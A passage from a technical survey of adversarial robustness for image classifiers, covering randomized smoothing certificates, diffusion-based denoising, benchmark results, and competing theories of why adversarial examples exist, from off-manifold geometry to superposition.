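We know how often f returns the top class for noisy copies of x, and we need to know how often it does so for noisy copies of x + δ, where δ is a perturbation. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the worst case, the classifier that returns the top class least often around x + δ among all those that return it with probability p_A around x.

An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about the most powerful statistical tests, shows that the worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. This boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the centre of the noise towards it by ‖δ‖₂ lowers the probability of the top class to

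Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

With two classes, the top class keeps its majority as long as this lower bound exceeds ½, which holds when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.4 leaves the top class with a probability of at least Φ(1.28 − 0.8), or about 0.68.

The proof holds for any f, including a neural network, a network with a preprocessor in front of it, or a random function. Gradient masking cannot inflate the certified radius, because the calculation uses no gradients and no attack. If f classifies noisy inputs poorly, p_A is low and the radius is small or there is no certificate, but any certificate given is still valid.

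Unlike the training penalties, smoothing also guarantees smoothness everywhere in input space, not only near the training points. Cohen and colleagues note that applying Φ⁻¹ to the probability of any class gives a function that changes by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ when the input moves by δ.

However, smoothing does not by itself straighten a tilted decision boundary. Smoothing leaves a linear two-class classifier unchanged, and the certified radius is the true distance to the boundary. In the two-dimensional example with a = 10, the radius at (1, 0) would still be 0.0995. A larger radius requires a base classifier that classifies noisy inputs more accurately.

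### Estimating the radius

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound exceeds ½, return the class and the corresponding radius. Otherwise abstain.

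The probability of issuing a wrong certificate is at most 0.1% per input, so up to about ten of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could have one. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, the procedure therefore cannot certify a radius of 1, however good the classifier is.

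Predicting without a certificate takes far fewer copies. The system abstains unless a statistical test shows that the leading class is clearly ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the true majority class, but can make the vote close enough that the system abstains.

### Adding a denoiser

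The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ = 0.5, its typical length on a CIFAR-10 image is about 28, more than 40 times the certified radius of 0.64. Ordinary classifiers fail on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) keeps an existing classifier h and puts a denoiser D in front of it. The base classifier is then f(x + ε) = h(D(x + ε)), and the theorem applies to the combination. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defence itself has added, which is much easier to train for than removing the attacker's perturbation, as Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder had to do. An attacker may still find directions that D amplifies, but the certificate already accounts for the worst perturbation within its radius.

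Salman and colleagues compared two ways of training the denoiser. One minimises the pixel error, and the other trains the denoiser so that h gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one. The second worked better on CIFAR-10. Its objective resembles the one used to train Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser, a defence that PGD had reduced to 0% accuracy.

Researchers measure these defences by certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the denoiser raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%. For the case where they could only query the classifier, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser on substitute networks and still reached 31%. They also applied the method to four commercial image-recognition services.

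### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a publicly available diffusion model with a publicly available classifier and trained neither. As in DiffPure, the diffusion model expects an image scaled by √a with noise of variance 1 − a, so they chose the time step at which

σ² = (1 − a)/a

and multiplied the noisy image by √a. On pixel values between 0 and 1, noise of 0.5 corresponds to noise of 1 on the diffusion model's own scale, which runs from −1 to 1. This gives a = 0.5, so the multiplier is about 0.71.

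They then used the model's first estimate of the clean image instead of removing the noise gradually. According to *DiffSmooth* (2023), this one-step estimate approximates the average of the images that the full process could produce. It is blurry but mostly faithful to the original, while the full random process tends to introduce sharp details that can belong to another class. A deterministic multi-step procedure avoided much of this problem. At σ = 1 it raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it took 35 network evaluations per image instead of one.

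Diffusion models also beat denoisers trained for a single noise level. On CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of images denoised by a model trained only at that level, and 72.3% of images denoised by one trained on the usual wide range of noise levels.

On ImageNet, the combination reached 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. Its classifier was pretrained on extra data, which probably accounts for part of the gain. At radius 3, the combination reached only 13.1%, while an earlier method that trained the classifier for smoothing reached 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the denoiser adds content that wasn't in the original image when the noise is very strong.

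DiffPure also adds Gaussian noise before denoising, so a vote over its outputs would have a certificate. But its σ is only about 0.17, so even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify a radius of at most 0.65. The l-infinity attacks that Yuezhang and Wei ran at 8/255 had an average l2 length of 1.08, well outside that radius.

### Results since 2025

Researchers have recently tried to adapt the classifier to the denoiser's mistakes. If the noise is ε and the diffusion model estimates it as ε̂, the denoised image is x + σ(ε − ε̂), which can look unlike anything in the classifier's training data. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that produced especially misleading denoised images and trained the classifier on those images. This gave a certified accuracy of 46.6% on CIFAR-10 at radius 1, compared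 with 42.8% after training on randomly chosen noise.

Lei, Berner and colleagues merged the denoiser and the classifier into one network in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025). They trained it to represent an image the same way at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tuned it to predict classes. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 5.3% higher on average than that of Carlini and colleagues' method, and up to 11.6% higher at larger radii, while using about 85 times less computation.

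A third approach varies σ from image to image, because the best noise level differs widely between images. The original theorem requires the same σ everywhere, but *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proved that σ only needs to be constant within the certified ball. It uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ and a second to choose the class. Each has its own certified radius, and the smaller one applies to the final answer.

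The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet by l2 radius.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues, 2020 | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | – |

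The first four rows show results at the best noise level for each radius, while Sun and colleagues report results from a single system for all radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures, but they certified only 100 ImageNet images, so each of their percentages has a standard error of up to five points.

### Accuracy, norms and computing time

A larger σ allows larger certified radii but destroys more of the image. Sun and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 using the 2022 method with 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

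| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

Accuracy at radius 0 is accuracy on clean images. The classifier used in 2022 was 97.9% accurate without noise, so even the smallest σ noticeably lowers accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still describes smoothing as certifying only against small attacks and lowering accuracy on legitimate inputs.

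The guarantee also depends on the norm. Covering every l-infinity change of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image requires an l2 radius of about 1.74. With σ = 0.5, the base classifier must give the same answer on at least 99.975% of noisy copies. The best certified accuracy at radius 1.75 in Sun and colleagues' comparison was 8.8%, whereas good adversarially trained networks classify about half of images correctly under strong attacks at 8/255. These figures are not directly comparable, because the certified figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy and covers many perturbations that the l-infinity limit excludes, while the figure under attack is an upper bound.

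*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares l2 certificates with l-infinity attacks of the same numerical size, but warns that the certificates do not cover all such attacks. The suitable kind of noise depends on the norm. For l1 attacks on CIFAR-10 at radius 1, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists certified accuracies of 59.4% for an earlier method with uniform noise and 38.8% for one with Laplace noise.

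Certification is slow because each input needs thousands of classifications. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. At that rate, according to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Adding a diffusion denoiser makes it slower. The CIFAR-10 system from 2022 processed 825 noisy images per second on a more powerful graphics card, so 100,000 copies took about two minutes. One multi-step method needed up to 52 minutes for a single ImageNet image, according to Lei and colleagues. The Laplace-bridged method replaces much of the sampling with calculations on a linear approximation of the network, and reportedly certifies almost ten times faster than standard smoothing.

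### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays constant near an input, not that it is correct. If the smoothed classifier mistakes a dog for a cat and p_A is 0.9, the wrong answer gets a radius of 0.64, just as a correct one would. Certified accuracy excludes such errors only because researchers know the labels of the test images. A classifier that always answers "cat" would receive the maximum radius for every input but be 10% accurate on CIFAR-10.

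The input does not have to resemble the training data either. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the Gaussian bounds hold for any network architecture and any input x. If the base classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a noise image "frog", that image gets a certified radius of 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, although it shows no frog. In the two-dimensional example, the classifier with a vertical boundary has an exact certified radius of 5 at the point (5, 100), even though the training data do not determine that point's correct label.

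## Whether adversarial examples lie off the data manifold

MagNet and many later purifiers assume that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. If some lie on it, neither projecting inputs onto the manifold nor flattening the classifier in directions normal to it will stop those.

According to the off-manifold explanation, adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, and classifiers fail on them because ordinary training does not constrain classifiers away from the data. The first claim is nearly trivial, since almost any step from an image leaves the manifold.

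### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed boundary tilting as an alternative to Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that many small changes add up in high dimension. They objected that the clean image's score also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of the change in score to the score itself stays the same. To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the images took a perturbation with an l2 norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large size, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

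They also built a linear classification problem that has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noise, so an attacker who follows the gradient has to turn the right half grey and then the opposite colour. By that point a person would also assign the image to the other class.

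Tanay and Griffin therefore looked at the angle of the boundary. They compared it with the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class whose average image is closer. A boundary can tilt far from this reference without losing accuracy if it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another. Turning the classifier's weight vector towards the second direction, from 9 to 81 degrees, changes only 0.2% of classifications. But for a point one unit from the centre, the distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16. In the low-variance direction, the boundary is then 158 standard deviations from that point, so no ordinary test set would reveal the problem.

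In the earlier two-dimensional example, the tilt came from an initial weight that training never changed. Tanay and Griffin found another source in linear support vector machines, which used low-variance directions to fit the last few difficult training examples when regularisation was too weak. Stronger regularisation turned the boundary back towards the reference. They did not attribute all adversarial examples to overfitting, because the most accurate linear classifier can differ from the nearest-centroid one. In that case, a classifier has to be somewhat fragile to reach the highest accuracy.

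### A proof for two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended the argument to networks of the form

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ σ(wᵢ · x),

where σ is the ReLU function and the sum runs over m hidden units. The input has d values. Each weight vector wᵢ starts with random Gaussian entries of variance 1/d, and each output weight uᵢ stays fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. All the training data lie in a flat subspace of dimension d − ℓ, which leaves ℓ normal directions.

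The derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ is always a combination of training inputs, so gradient descent never changes ŵᵢ, the normal part of wᵢ. At a point x₀ in the subspace, the normal part of the network's input gradient is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the k hidden units that are active there. These vectors are still random, so the sum has an expected squared length of kℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues proved that the sum's length is at least √(kℓ/(2md)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the units are active and 99% of the directions are normal, this lower bound is about 0.5, however long the training lasts.

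A large gradient at one point does not guarantee an adversarial example nearby, because the slope may change. A second theorem therefore constructs the perturbation. It adds up the vectors ŵᵢ of all units with a negative output weight and subtracts those of all units with a positive one. Moving x₀ in this direction raises the input to the negative units and lowers the input to the positive ones, which turns a positive answer negative. The opposite step turns a negative answer positive. The required length is at most

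8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active units whose output weight opposes the current answer. The direction does not depend on x₀, so a single direction works for every input in the subspace. If each input value has a typical size of about 1, the length of x₀ grows like √d. The output at the training points nearest the boundary grows much more slowly, so the perturbation becomes relatively small in high dimension.

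The second theorem requires many more normal directions than hidden units, with ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)log(m²d). For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, this allows at most eight hidden units if the logarithm is natural. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof. The theorem about the gradient does not require it.

The proof also suggests two remedies that shrink ŵᵢ. Training can start from smaller random weights or add a penalty on the squared weights. The penalty multiplies ŵᵢ by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. If ηλ is 0.0001, less than 1% of ŵᵢ remains after 50,000 steps. Melamed and colleagues tried smaller initial weights in the first layer of a three-layer network, using MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. This increased the perturbation length needed for attacks off the subspace and for unrestricted attacks,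 but barely changed it for attacks within the subspace.

These results depend on an exactly flat manifold with no variation in the normal directions. About 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10 lies in a flat subspace of 216 dimensions, but the other 5% is enough for training to change the weights outside it. The real manifold is presumably also curved, so a direction normal at one image may be tangent at another. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

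### Codimension and dimples

In 2018, Marc Khoury and Dylan Hadfield-Menell emphasised the codimension of the data manifold, which is the number of directions normal to it. This equals the dimension of the input space minus that of the manifold. A high codimension gives an attacker many ways to leave the manifold. It also makes adversarial training inefficient, because small balls around the training points cover little of the region around the manifold.

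Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel proposed the dimpled manifold model in 2021. On their account, the decision boundary moves close to the whole image manifold early in training, then slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. An image of a cat might lie just above the boundary and an image of a dog just below it. The attacker only has to cross the shallow dimple. This step is nearly perpendicular to the manifold, so it looks like noise rather than the other animal. According to Melamed and colleagues, the 2021 experiments showed boundaries staying close to the manifold on both synthetic and realistic data.

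Adversarial training appears to move adversarial examples closer to the image manifold. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that they were closer for networks trained against stronger attacks. The paper conjectures that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along low-variance directions, which leaves the attacker with changes that resemble real differences between images.

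### Measuring the distance from the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how far ordinary adversarial examples lie from the data manifold. They made a synthetic dataset, FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Because they knew how each image was generated, they could search for the transformation that produced the image closest to an adversarial example. The search almost always returned the original image. The adversarial example's distance from the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, as it would be if the perturbation were perpendicular to the manifold.

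The result was similar on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Its manifold is unknown, so Stutz and colleagues approximated it around each test image with the flat subspace through that image and its 50 nearest neighbours.

Both measurements support the claim that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, but they are weak evidence about what causes them. On average, only 6.4% of the squared length of a random perturbation to a 784-pixel EMNIST image lies within a 50-dimensional subspace, so the perturbation's distance from the subspace is about 97% of its length. Random noise would therefore also appear to leave the manifold at nearly a right angle, although it rarely fools a classifier. On FONTS, the search kept the letter and typeface fixed, so a change from one typeface towards another would have counted as leaving the manifold.

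### Errors on a manifold that is known exactly

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also titled *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided having to estimate the manifold by using a dataset of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Training examples are random points on the spheres, with one class on the sphere of radius 1 and the other on the sphere of radius 1.3.

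"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from two concentric spheres, and the network made no errors on 20 million new random points. The paper then attacked the network with PGD, rescaling the point to its original radius after every step so that it stayed on its sphere and kept its correct label. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

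These adversarial examples lie exactly on the data manifold, so being off it cannot explain them. However, they are not especially close to the original inputs. The spheres are only 0.3 apart, so even the best possible boundary is only 0.15 from each.

A simpler network shows how errors can exist on the manifold and yet almost never appear in random tests. With squares in place of ReLUs, the decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

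Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ² = 1,

where z is a rotated version of the input. The network is perfect only if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. For a random point on the inner sphere, the sum is close to the average of the coefficients, because each zᵢ² is about 1/500. If the average is right, individual errors cancel. An attacker can instead move to a point where most of the length lies along directions with αᵢ above 1, and the sum then exceeds 1.

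When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, most of its coefficients were wrong, but it made no errors on 20 million random points. The paper gives the number of wrong coefficients as 325 in one place and 394 in another, with estimated error rates of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹. With unlimited training data, the same type of network learned a perfect boundary. When they started another run from a perfect boundary, further training on the average loss made some coefficients wrong.

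Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for every classifier on this dataset. If a classifier is wrong on a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error on the sphere is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions. The errors are farthest away on average when they form a single cap, like the region around a pole. But in high dimension, nearly all of a sphere's area lies close to its equator. A cap with 1% of the area therefore reaches almost to the equator, and most points are near its edge. For n = 500, the formula gives these limits.

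| Error rate | Largest possible average distance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.104 |
| 0.01% | 0.166 |
| One in a million | 0.213 |
| One in a billion | 0.268 |

Doubling the distance from 0.104 requires cutting the error rate by a factor of about 6,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three architectures and five training-set sizes, and the networks came close to this limit whenever their error rate was high enough to measure. They could therefore become much more robust on the sphere only by making fewer errors, and a smoothness penalty could help only if it also reduced the error rate.

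The limit is probably less strict for photographs, because each sphere is a 499-dimensional manifold, whereas Salvatore and colleagues estimated 20 dimensions for a class of CIFAR-10 images. With 20 dimensions, the formula gives a distance of about half the radius at an error rate of 1%, which is not a small perturbation. Their estimate is a lower bound, so the true dimension may be higher and the limit stricter. In Gilmer and colleagues' tests, the attack found no errors on spheres below 100 dimensions.

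### On-manifold adversarial examples for images

Stutz and colleagues looked for on-manifold errors in images by attacking the inputs of a generative model. For each class they trained a VAE-GAN, which combines an autoencoder with a GAN's discriminator. The attack encodes an image x as a short code z and searches for

max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3 of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y),

where ζ is a change to the code and dec is the decoder. Every image the attack tries comes from the decoder, so it lies on the learned manifold by construction. For FONTS, Stutz and colleagues used the known transformations instead of a VAE-GAN.

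Adversarial examples that lie on the data manifold exist for all four datasets tested (FONTS, EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, which contains photographs of faces), though they were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes had a visible meaning, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. They were usually larger in pixel space than ordinary perturbations, which explains why an unrestricted attack tends to leave the manifold.

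The FONTS result is the firmest because its decoder is exact. The other results depend on a VAE-GAN, whose imperfect decoder can produce images that lie off the true manifold. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this, and the low quality of the generated faces was an obvious limitation on CelebA. The correct label also depends on the VAE-GAN. The attack treats every image from the decoder for the digit 8 as an 8, so if the decoder produces something closer to a 3, a classifier that labels it "3" would count as fooled.

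An on-manifold adversarial example is, like a test error, a plausible new image that the classifier gets wrong, so Stutz and colleagues describe on-manifold robustness as essentially generalisation. They varied the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, with five networks at each size. More data improved both generalisation and on-manifold robustness but did not affect robustness to ordinary adversarial examples. This fits the off-manifold explanation, because more images on the manifold add no information about how the classifier should behave off it. Adversarial training on the manifold also improved accuracy on clean images.

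Stutz and colleagues also disputed an earlier claim that robustness and accuracy inherently conflict. They argued that the adversarial examples in the theoretical case for this claim included perturbations that change the true label. They thought adversarial training on enough data could make a network both robust and accurate.

### Whether perturbations contain useful features

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial perturbations exploit patterns that predict the class but that people cannot recognise. They perturbed images until a network misclassified them, then labelled each image with the network's wrong answer, so a dog that the network called a cat was labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images still learned to classify ordinary images correctly, even though the training labels looked wrong to a person.

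This is a problem for the view that adversarial examples lie purely off the manifold. A pattern that helps classify clean images must vary among them, so changing it moves an image at least partly along the manifold.

Shamir and colleagues replied that the dimpled manifold model could also explain the result. The new network can learn from the mislabelled images which side of the old boundary belongs to which class, so it can form a similar boundary without any hidden useful patterns.

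The two-dimensional example from earlier shows that this reply needs a further assumption. Suppose the old classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 10x₂. An attacker moves (1, 0) to about (0.985, −0.149), which gets the label "negative", and (−1, 0) to about (−0.985, 0.149), which gets the label "positive". The old rule, the sign of x₂ and the sign of −x₁ all fit these two examples perfectly. On clean data, where x₂ is zero, the old rule is always right, the sign of x₂ gives no answer, and the sign of −x₁ is always wrong. A new network trained on the mislabelled data therefore need not recover the old boundary, so the dimpled manifold model also needs an explanation of why training would prefer the rule that works on clean images.

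### Transfer between networks

Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet using perturbations that transfer between networks. In Melamed and colleagues' proof, the harmful normal direction depends only on the network's initial random weights. Two networks with different initial weights would therefore have almost unrelated harmful directions. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, the cosine between them would typically be about 0.02. Random weights left over from initialisation therefore cannot explain why perturbations transfer, so some of what the attacker exploits must come from the data or from features the architectures share.

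Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, tried to make perturbations transfer better between networks by keeping the attack near the manifold. They assume that different networks have similar boundaries near natural images and less similar ones elsewhere. At each step, their attack passes the perturbed image through an "anchoring" operation that is meant to remove the off-manifold part, and computes the gradient through this operation. The attack also learns a better starting perturbation by testing it on slightly varied copies of the network under attack.

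Perturbations were made with PGD on a ResNet-50, using 5,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 0.03, and tested on 12 other networks to measure their average success rates.

| Attack | Success rate on other networks |
|---|---|
| PGD | 15.24% |
| PGD with anchoring | 20.21% |
| PGD with learned starting point | 20.04% |
| PGD with both | 28.59% |

The connection with the manifold is weak, because the standard anchoring operation only resizes the image. Resizing removes fine detail, and attackers already used random resizing to stop perturbations from fitting one network too closely. The operation also affects only the gradients, so the final image is never moved back to the manifold. Liu and colleagues support their interpretation with changes in the networks' internal features and plots of the loss, neither of which measures distance from a manifold. Anchoring with some diffusion models raised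 the success rate by another four to five points, which is somewhat better evidence for the geometric explanation because these models learn what natural images look like.

### Superposition as a cause

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples arise from superposition inside the network, an explanation that doesn't require estimating the data manifold. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This works well when only a few features are active at a time, because they interfere little, but an attacker can activate many features slightly. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.05, the target rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25, even though the attacker never changed it directly.

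Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the training data, the more superposition the network develops. Vulnerability to perturbations 10% as long as the input generally increased with superposition, except for a dip when features shared dimensions in opposite pairs. The causal link also ran the other way, since adversarial training reduced superposition. The ordinary networks had about twice the average interference of the robust ones.

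The evidence from larger networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18 networks that others had trained on ImageNet for different levels of robustness. They measured superposition by how well sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activity using a few features at a time, could reconstruct the activity of the hidden layers. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activity better. Adversarial training may have made the activity easier to reconstruct for some other reason, though they could not think of one. They also could not change superposition directly in a network this large, so they could not test whether it causes the vulnerability there.

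Superposition could also explain the result with mislabelled images, because a perturbation that works through interference activates combinations of features that are useful in their own right. This explanation is partly compatible with the off-manifold one. In the small networks, the data have only a few active features at a time, so an input that slightly activates dozens of them is unlike any normal input. The perturbed input is still off the data manifold, but the network's error comes from how it stores features rather than from weights that training left untouched. Salvatore and colleagues propose another cause, that the set of inputs a network confidently assigns to a class has so many dimensions that every image lies close to it.

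## What smoothness-trained classifiers do away from the data

Smoothness training greatly changes how a classifier behaves just off the data manifold. Far from the data, its effect is indirect and incomplete, and even the most robust networks still classify images that are meaningless to people with high confidence.

### Measuring sensitivity off the manifold

Srinivas and colleagues compare how much a classifier responds to noise normal to the data manifold with how much it responds to noise in all directions. Let f be one of its outputs, u a small Gaussian perturbation and u_off the part of u normal to the manifold. Their measure is

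ρ = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²].

A value near zero means that leaving the manifold hardly affects the output. For small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ ∇f · u, and the mean square of this is σ²‖∇f‖². Noise normal to the manifold acts only on the normal part of the gradient, so as σ goes to zero

ρ → ‖(I − Pₓ)∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖².

For small noise, a classifier is therefore robust off the manifold exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold. The tilted two-dimensional classifier with a = 10 has ρ = 100/101, or about 0.99, and the one with the vertical boundary has ρ = 0. For larger noise, the equivalence depends on the manifold's shape, because a long step away from a curved surface can meet it again.

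A gradient penalty applies equally in all directions, but flattening the classifier raises the loss on the data only in directions along the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues therefore predicted that as the penalty got stronger, sensitivity off the manifold would fall first, and sensitivity along it would fall only if accuracy fell too.

### Three regimes of robustness

The experiments used ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, with Gaussian noise on the images, or adversarially with an l2 budget. Each method was applied at many strengths, with ten random seeds. An autoencoder whose narrowest layer had 128 values provided an estimate of the data manifold, with a 128-dimensional tangent space at every image. The experiments then measured how far random perturbations of a fixed length, either within this tangent space or perpendicular to it, moved the vector of class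 probabilities.

With little regularisation, the networks reacted more strongly to steps off the manifold than to steps along it. Stronger regularisation steadily reduced the reaction to steps off the manifold, but at first barely changed the reaction to steps along it. Past a certain strength, the reaction to steps along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The pattern was the same for all three training methods.

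| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | Normal | High |
| Bayes-aligned | Low | Normal | High |
| Excessive | Low | Low | Falls sharply |

The middle regime is named after the Bayes optimal classifier, the ideal classifier given the true distribution of each class's data. Srinivas and colleagues prove that this classifier's gradients lie along the manifold, and more narrowly along the directions that carry information about the class. The gradients of real networks also most resembled the score of a diffusion model, which points towards more probable images, in the middle regime, and the resemblance was weaker with either less or more regularisation. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that training should not push robustness beyond that of the Bayes optimal classifier, and that current benchmarks ignore this limit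 because they don't separate the two kinds of direction.

Another experiment placed the letter A above or below each MNIST digit. The letter carries no information about the class, so a good classifier should ignore changes to it. An ordinary network reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network.

These results support the prediction, but a classifier can be more robust off the manifold than along it and still have a gradient that points mostly off the manifold. The robustness comparison uses perturbations of equal length, and there are 2,944 normal directions but only 128 tangent ones. If the average normal direction affects the output as much as the average tangent direction, the normal part holds 2,944/3,072 of the gradient's squared length, so ρ is about 0.96. An l2 attacker who follows the gradient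 would then take a step almost entirely off the manifold. The two parts of the gradient would be equally long only if a random tangent step changed the output about 4.8 times as much as a random normal step of the same length.

The estimated manifold is also approximate. The tangent directions of an autoencoder with 128 values may include some along which real images hardly vary. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces this behaviour, only their measurements and the argument about the objective.

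### How little of the input space the training covers

The perturbations in these experiments were small, and so are the regions in which smoothness training acts. For CIFAR-10, an l-infinity budget of 8/255 surrounds each training image with a cube whose sides are 16/255 long. Together, the 50,000 cubes fill at most 50,000 × (16/255)³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻³⁶⁸⁹, of the space of possible images. In l2 distance, the corners of a cube lie 1.74 from its centre, while a uniformly random noise image typically lies more than 16 from any given photograph.

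Any change to an adversarially trained network's outputs that is confined to inputs outside these cubes leaves the training loss the same. This also holds for LLR, TRADES and every other penalty that evaluates the network only within the budget. The network's outputs on distant inputs therefore depend on its architecture, its initial weights and the optimiser. Smoothness training can affect these outputs indirectly, because the same weights process every input, but the objective doesn't require them to take any particular values.

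Even a classifier that is smooth over the whole input space can be highly confident far from the training data. If the gap between two logits changes by at most 0.5 per unit of l2 distance everywhere, it can still change by 10 over a distance of 20. In a two-class network, a gap of 10 gives a confidence of 99.995%.

### Why ReLU networks are confident far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that for ReLU networks, the most common architecture, multiplying almost any input x by a large enough number α brings the network's confidence in some class as close to 100% as we like.

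The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each.

1. The points αx form a straight ray from the origin. Since the regions are convex, the ray cannot leave a region and later return to it.
2. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some value of α the ray stays in one region for good.
3. In that region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are constants.
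4. The class with the largest vₖ · x leads every other class by an amount that grows in proportion to α, so its softmax probability tends to 1.

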